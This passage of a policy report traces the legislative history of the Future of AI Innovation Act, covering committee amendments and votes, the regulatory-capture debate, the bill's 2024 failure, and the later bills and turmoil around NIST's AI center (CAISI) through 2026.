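With dozens of amendments on file and 32 other bills waiting, delay was a real danger. But accepting the language meant that Democrats would need agreement to remove it later, when on July 31 they could have kept it out with their own votes. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the vote, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, described the institute, the testbeds and the prizes but did not mention section 304.

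### What else the committee added

Klobuchar's motion identified the amendments only by senator and number: three from Ted Budd of North Carolina, two from Cruz, three from Brian Schatz of Hawaii and one from Young. The sponsors of some provisions are therefore uncertain. One of Schatz's amendments, which the Senate Commerce Committee published separately, expanded the list of subjects for prize competitions. Besides explainability and obsolete government software, it added cybersecurity for AI-related intellectual property, such as models and algorithms.

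The reported bill has three larger additions that were not in the substitute filed in the U.S. Senate. The first barred any entity under the "ownership, control, or influence" of the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from using the AI Safety Institute's resources. Control included the power to choose board members, even if a government had not yet used that power.

However, the definition was tied to classified information. A government counted as controlling a company only if its power over the company could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm a contract that required such access. That test makes sense for a defense contractor but is awkward for a chatbot developer with no classified work. NIST would have had to write more detailed criteria. It might also have had to define "resources", since it could hardly stop a Chinese company from reading guidelines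 on its public website.

Section 303 would have created a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement), a nonprofit outside the government that could raise private money to support NIST. The foundation could have paid for research, improved NIST's facilities and given fellowships or stipends to guest researchers there. It would have had a year to write a plan to become financially self-supporting within five years.

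The foundation could have transferred donated money to NIST, which would have partly made up for the AI Safety Institute's lost power to accept gifts, but with more safeguards. It would have had to publish the names of its donors and any conditions on their gifts, and board members could not have taken part in decisions affecting their own financial interests. No Commerce Department employee could have been a voting member of the board.

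Section 305 dealt with "temporary fellows", defined broadly enough to include contractors, consultants and anyone else working for an agency who was not a federal employee. Before a fellow did any AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency's head would both have had to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only officials may do. Each agency's inspector general would have audited the arrangement every year, including who was paying the fellows. Cruz probably proposed this section, given his remarks that morning about AI companies placing people in government, but the motion does not confirm it.

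### The charge of regulatory capture

In his prepared opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz accused large AI companies of "regulatory capture", which he called "a tale as old as time". He said they exaggerated the dangers of their products and then asked the government to save them from themselves. He also said they "systematically" placed former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where these people wrote frameworks and bills on the responsible use of AI. The companies, he said, then applauded the resulting bureaucracy, which would protect them from competitors.

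Some evidence supported this. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed S. 4178 that week, according to the newsletter Transformer. Rebecca Heilweil of FedScoop reported that OpenAI also supported two of the other AI bills and that Google supported at least two more. S. 4178 would have required NIST to consult the AI Safety Institute Consortium at least four times a year, giving companies a regular say in how the government tested their products. The section on the consortium had no conflict-of-interest rules like those for the foundation. An institute that depended on companies to volunteer their models would also have had a reason to avoid offending them.

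But regulation usually protects large companies by imposing requirements that start-ups cannot afford to meet, such as licenses or compulsory tests. S. 4178 contained neither and gave NIST no new enforcement authority, so a start-up could have ignored the institute. Cruz himself said later in the session that a different bill, by John Thune and Klobuchar, was the only AI bill that day that contemplated mandatory standards.

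The bill's supporters were also more varied than Cruz suggested. Cantwell entered the July letter organized by ITI and ARI into the record and said it was hard to get the consumer group Public Knowledge and the data-analysis company Palantir to sign the same letter. The Center for AI Policy, which worries about catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the committee's vote in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024). Such groups had no commercial reason to protect OpenAI from competition, though they can misjudge whom a law will serve.

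Cruz's charge was therefore weak as a prediction that S. 4178 would shut out smaller companies, but stronger as a warning about who would write the standards, especially if a later Congress or a regulator made them compulsory. The obvious remedies would have been conflict-of-interest rules for the consortium and limits on officials' dealings with their former employers, but Section 305 provided neither. It covered only people who were not federal employees, so it would not have applied to officials the government had hired from AI companies. A senior Republican aide had cited such hires to Axios as evidence of capture.

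### The votes

The committee approved S. 4178 by voice vote, so there is no record of who opposed it. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) listed these results for the day's AI bills:

| Bill | Main purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Authorize the AI Safety Institute | Voice vote |
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Shared computing and data for researchers | 19 to 7 |
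| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Scholarships and training | Voice vote |
| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI | Voice vote |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Transparency and risk assessment for high-impact AI | Voice vote |
| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Pilot program of testbeds | Voice vote, in a block |
| Promoting U.S. Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | American participation in setting AI standards | Voice vote, in a block |
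| Small Business AI Training Act (S. 4487) | Training materials for small businesses | Voice vote, in a block |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (S. 4596) | Public information on AI's benefits and risks | Voice vote, in a block |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 4569) | Removal of nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes | Voice vote, in a block |

All seven votes against the CREATE AI Act came from Republicans. Cruz had first tried to bar agencies from putting taxpayers' data into the research resource without their written consent, but the committee voted him down 14 to 12. Cantwell answered that the resource would use publicly available, anonymized data.

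The Thune-Klobuchar bill (S. 3312) divided Republicans. Cruz wanted to limit its enforcement provisions to AI in critical infrastructure, so that hospitals, banks and colleges would not face another regulator. Thune, a South Dakota Republican, replied that the bill already excluded organizations subject to similar rules elsewhere, and presented it as a "light-touch" alternative to Biden's executive order. Cruz's amendment failed on a voice vote.

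Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) described Cruz's failed amendments as a sign that committee work would become more political as the election approached. The Center for AI Policy was more optimistic and called the votes on its four favored bills "nearly unanimous". Seven members opposed one of the four, the CREATE AI Act, and the committee approved the other three without counting votes.

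## Why the bills did not pass, and what followed

The Senate left for its August recess soon after the markup. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, the law firm Mintz said the bills were unlikely to pass in an election year because Congress had so little time left to debate them. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate majority leader and a cosponsor of S. 4178, had suggested getting around this by adding bills on election deepfakes to the spending bill due in September, and perhaps other AI legislation to the defense bill due in December.

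### The House bill

The House had no counterpart to S. 4178 until September 9, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). His first cosponsors were Ted Lieu, the Democrat who led the House's AI task force with him, and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee. The committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote two days later, according to The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, but the full House never voted on it.

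As introduced, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have had NIST set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The center would have done much the same work as the AI Safety Institute, without "safety" in its name. The bill covered little else, while S. 4178 also dealt with testbeds, datasets, prizes and foreign alliances.

| | H.R. 9497 as introduced | S. 4178 as reported |
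|---|---|---|
| Deadline to establish the body | None | 90 days after enactment |
| Head | The head of NIST or a designee | No provision |
| Research on measuring AI | Broad, including common definitions of AI safety | Metrics and methods for testing AI systems |
| Money authorized for the body | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | None specified |
| End date for the body | 6 years after enactment | None |
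| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | No provision | Included |
| Use of a company's information to regulate it | Barred | No provision |
| Limits on agencies' advice about bias in AI (section 304) | Absent | Included |

The House bill was in some ways the weaker guarantee. NIST would have had to establish the center only if Congress provided the money, and the listed activities were optional ones that the center's work "may include". The center would have closed after six years unless Congress renewed it. The Future of Life Institute noted that NIST's special authority to hire technical experts would have expired in 2029, before the center itself.

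The two bills also protected companies differently. S. 4178 relied on secrecy, while H.R. 9497 would have banned federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information a company gave NIST to regulate that company. The Future of Life Institute called the ban "highly risky" because it would have applied even if the information revealed an urgent danger.

### The defense bill and the last weeks

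In October, ITI and ARI asked congressional leaders to settle on one text by the end of the year. SIIA wanted a larger package. Its *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), sent on October 29, recommended both institute bills along with research, education and deepfake bills. SIIA argued that a federal body would help head off state laws. It acknowledged that "concerns have been raised in Congress" about authorizing one, but did not say who had raised them.

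Donald Trump won the presidency a week later, and Republicans won control of the Senate. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* described members of both parties, especially Republicans, as still optimistic about making the institute permanent, and named the National Defense Authorization Act as one possible vehicle. Attaching the text to that act would have avoided a separate vote on it in either chamber.

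The negotiators published their final defense bill on December 7, and it did not authorize the institute. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) said that people had expected the defense bill to be the last chance to pass AI bills in that Congress. The defense bill's AI provisions concerned the military and included pilot programs in biotechnology and ways to improve work at defense facilities. The House passed the bill on December 11, and the Senate passed it 85 to 14 on December 18.

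Congress also had to keep the government funded past December 20. Party leaders published a long spending bill on December 17, but after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, Congress passed a much shorter one that did nothing for the institute. There are no known reports that the longer bill would have authorized the institute either.

Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the U.S. Senate on December 18, four and a half months after the committee's vote. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar as No. 725. The number did not put it behind 724 other bills, because the majority leader can choose what to bring up. But there were only two ways to pass it:

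- The Senate could have passed it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.
- Schumer could have moved to take it up. If opponents had refused to end debate, he would have needed 60 votes and several days of floor time, possibly twice.

The Senate finished its legislative work for the year on December 21. Even if it had passed the bill by then, the House would have had to pass the same text before January 3, 2025, when the 118th Congress ended and every unfinished bill lapsed.

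The late filing probably did not cause the failure. Congress can add a bill's text to a defense act whether or not a committee has formally reported the bill, and the defense negotiators had finished 11 days before the filing. By December 18, Cantwell was probably just completing the committee's paperwork.

### Weighing the explanations

Lack of floor time explains why supporters needed a must-pass bill, but not why they failed to add the institute to one. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, so the lack of time was partly a result of his priorities.

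The best-documented obstacle was Cruz's opposition. Axios (2024) reported on December 12 that he was one of a few Republican senators who had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. It did not name the others. Cruz said he saw the AI measures as extending the Biden administration's and the Democrats' approach to regulation. At the July markup, according to MeriTalk, he had said that S. 4178 "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute".

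How Cruz blocked the bill is less clear. Negotiators on the defense act usually leave out a provision in another committee's jurisdiction if that committee's leaders object, and Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. This would explain why the bill was left out even though Roger Wicker, a cosponsor of S. 4178, was the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee and one of the main negotiators. But nobody involved has publicly described the decision in this much detail.

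Schumer blamed the election, saying that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation before the end of the year but that Senate Republicans walked away after Election Day. This is one party leader's account of the other party's conduct, and he also said that he and Johnson were still talking. But it is plausible. Republicans would soon control both chambers and the White House, and Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, so he had little reason to accept a bill in December that he could rewrite or ignore in January. The election cannot be the whole explanation, since Cruz had opposed the bill in July and SIIA knew of objections in October.

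There is less evidence that section 304 contributed to the bill's failure. Democrats had accepted Cruz's language expecting to remove it later, which would have taken away the main thing he had won. But he opposed the bill even with the section in it, and negotiators could have used the House text, which had nothing similar. None of the participants quoted in December mentioned section 304.

The differences between the two chambers' bills were probably not decisive either. The disagreements over money, secrecy and the end date were ordinary, and Young told Axios he would happily call the bill "something else" and edit it to meet anyone's concerns. He also claimed that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to it, which is hard to reconcile with Cruz's speech about regulatory capture, even if Young thought that speech was mistaken.

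The bill therefore most likely did not pass because Cruz and a few colleagues had been able to block it all along, and the election took away their reason to bargain.

### The research bills

The related research bills lapsed too. K&L Gates listed the CREATE AI Act among the bills that defense negotiators left out. Hickenlooper's office promised to reintroduce the VET AI Act, which dealt with outside evaluators of AI, if it did not pass, and Luján's office said he would reintroduce the TEST AI Act.

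The House Science Committee took up several of the ideas again in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to write the National AI Research Resource, by then a pilot program, into law. The committee also approved bills on AI education, on documenting AI models and on training people to build trustworthy AI. These resembled bills ITI had endorsed in 2024.

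### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

S. 4178 would have required the institute to be "known as" the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Because the bill did not pass, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change the name himself, and in June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, the new name reflected the administration's shift from AI safety toward rapid growth of the technology. CAISI stayed inside NIST and was supposed to be industry's main contact for AI testing and joint research. This was close to the institute's old role, so at least the testing role survived, although some people had expected Trump to abolish the institute.

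### The 2026 Senate bill

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026 as S. 3952, with Blackburn and Hickenlooper. Young was now the lead sponsor because his party held the majority. The bill would write CAISI into law under its 2025 name, although the first heading in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement still used the name "NIST AI Safety Institute".

Much of the section on the center is the same. In U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the mission, the 90-day deadline, the secrecy rules and the ban on entities controlled by certain foreign governments match the 2024 text. But the list of functions grew from seven to 17. The center would also have to:

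- help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems;
- examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- provide a toolkit for dealing with cybersecurity incidents that involve AI;
- study weak points in the supply of chips and other hardware;
- hold meetings twice a year to speed up national standards in fields such as agriculture and health care.

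Some of the other additions have little to do with testing models, such as a list of occupations that need AI training and a study of how the government could use AI against fraud. The work on weapons and cyberattacks, which in 2024 appeared mainly in the section on testbeds, fits the center better. The list of functions no longer includes the word "safety."

Section 304 and the foundation that would have raised private money for NIST are gone, but the audits of temporary fellows remain. The sponsors did not explain either removal. Democrats had wanted section 304 out, and Republicans probably had less reason to want it once their own president directed the agencies it was meant to restrain.

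At least four technology trade associations backed the new bill. SIIA, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance endorsed it in the sponsors' announcement, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) followed on March 16. No endorsement by ITI has been found, but that June ITI asked Congress for the bill's main provision, so its absence from the announcement does not show that it opposed the bill.

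### ITI and H.R. 9363

On June 11, 2026, Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee on ITI's behalf that Congress should "codify and increase funding for" CAISI. He said the center's work assessing frontier models and developing AI security standards was critical. He presented the proposal as a way to build on Trump's June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

The request took up one sentence of a long testimony, and Flynn did not name a bill or a dollar amount. He listed five bills to strengthen the Commerce Department's export control bureau and supported a $215 million increase in its budget. The difference partly reflects his audience, the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

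A week later, Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), more than a year after he had first planned to revive his 2024 bill. This time ITI endorsed a specific bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists only two endorsers, ITI and the nonprofit SeedAI, compared with eleven for H.R. 9497.

The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call, it would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032; Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes voluntary, confidential evaluations of frontier models and protection of companies' information from both public disclosure and regulatory use. If the summary is accurate, companies would get the main protections of both 2024 bills.

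The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25 without settling how much money the center needed. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. Committee chairman Brian Babin of Texas supported more money but did not want the figure to "undermine future progress on the bill".

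In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a framework that would put CAISI into law and override many state AI laws. ARI, ITI's partner in 2024, praised a separate bill by Lieu and Obernolte that would authorize CAISI with $10 million, but said the bill did not justify overriding state laws. A deal that links the center's authorization to overriding state laws could divide the groups that had lobbied for the center together.

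### The center and the bills in December 2026

No floor vote on either bill had been reported by early December 2026. According to Modern Action, another bill tracker, S. 3952 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in late August, and its last recorded action was a corrected reprint. Cruz now chairs that committee. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relayed a September report that Cruz was working on a bipartisan AI safety bill with Klobuchar and Thune, so he may no longer object to all legislation of this kind. Both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

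In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both pending bills would give the center a name that the administration does not use.

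The center also lost two directors. One lost the job within days in April 2026, and a successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, an arrangement that H.R. 9497 would have made permanent in 2024. The center had also stopped publishing its research by August, when members of Congress began asking why. It continued some public work, and on November 24 it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

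The White House has meanwhile taken a larger role in running the center. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought White House ties could bring the center more prominence and money.

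S. 3952 would not clearly prevent this. It would place the center inside NIST, but its section on the center neither says who should lead it nor protects the center's findings from political changes. The bill would, however, allow only the company and the center to see a company's confidential files, so White House officials who supervised the staff would have no right to read them.
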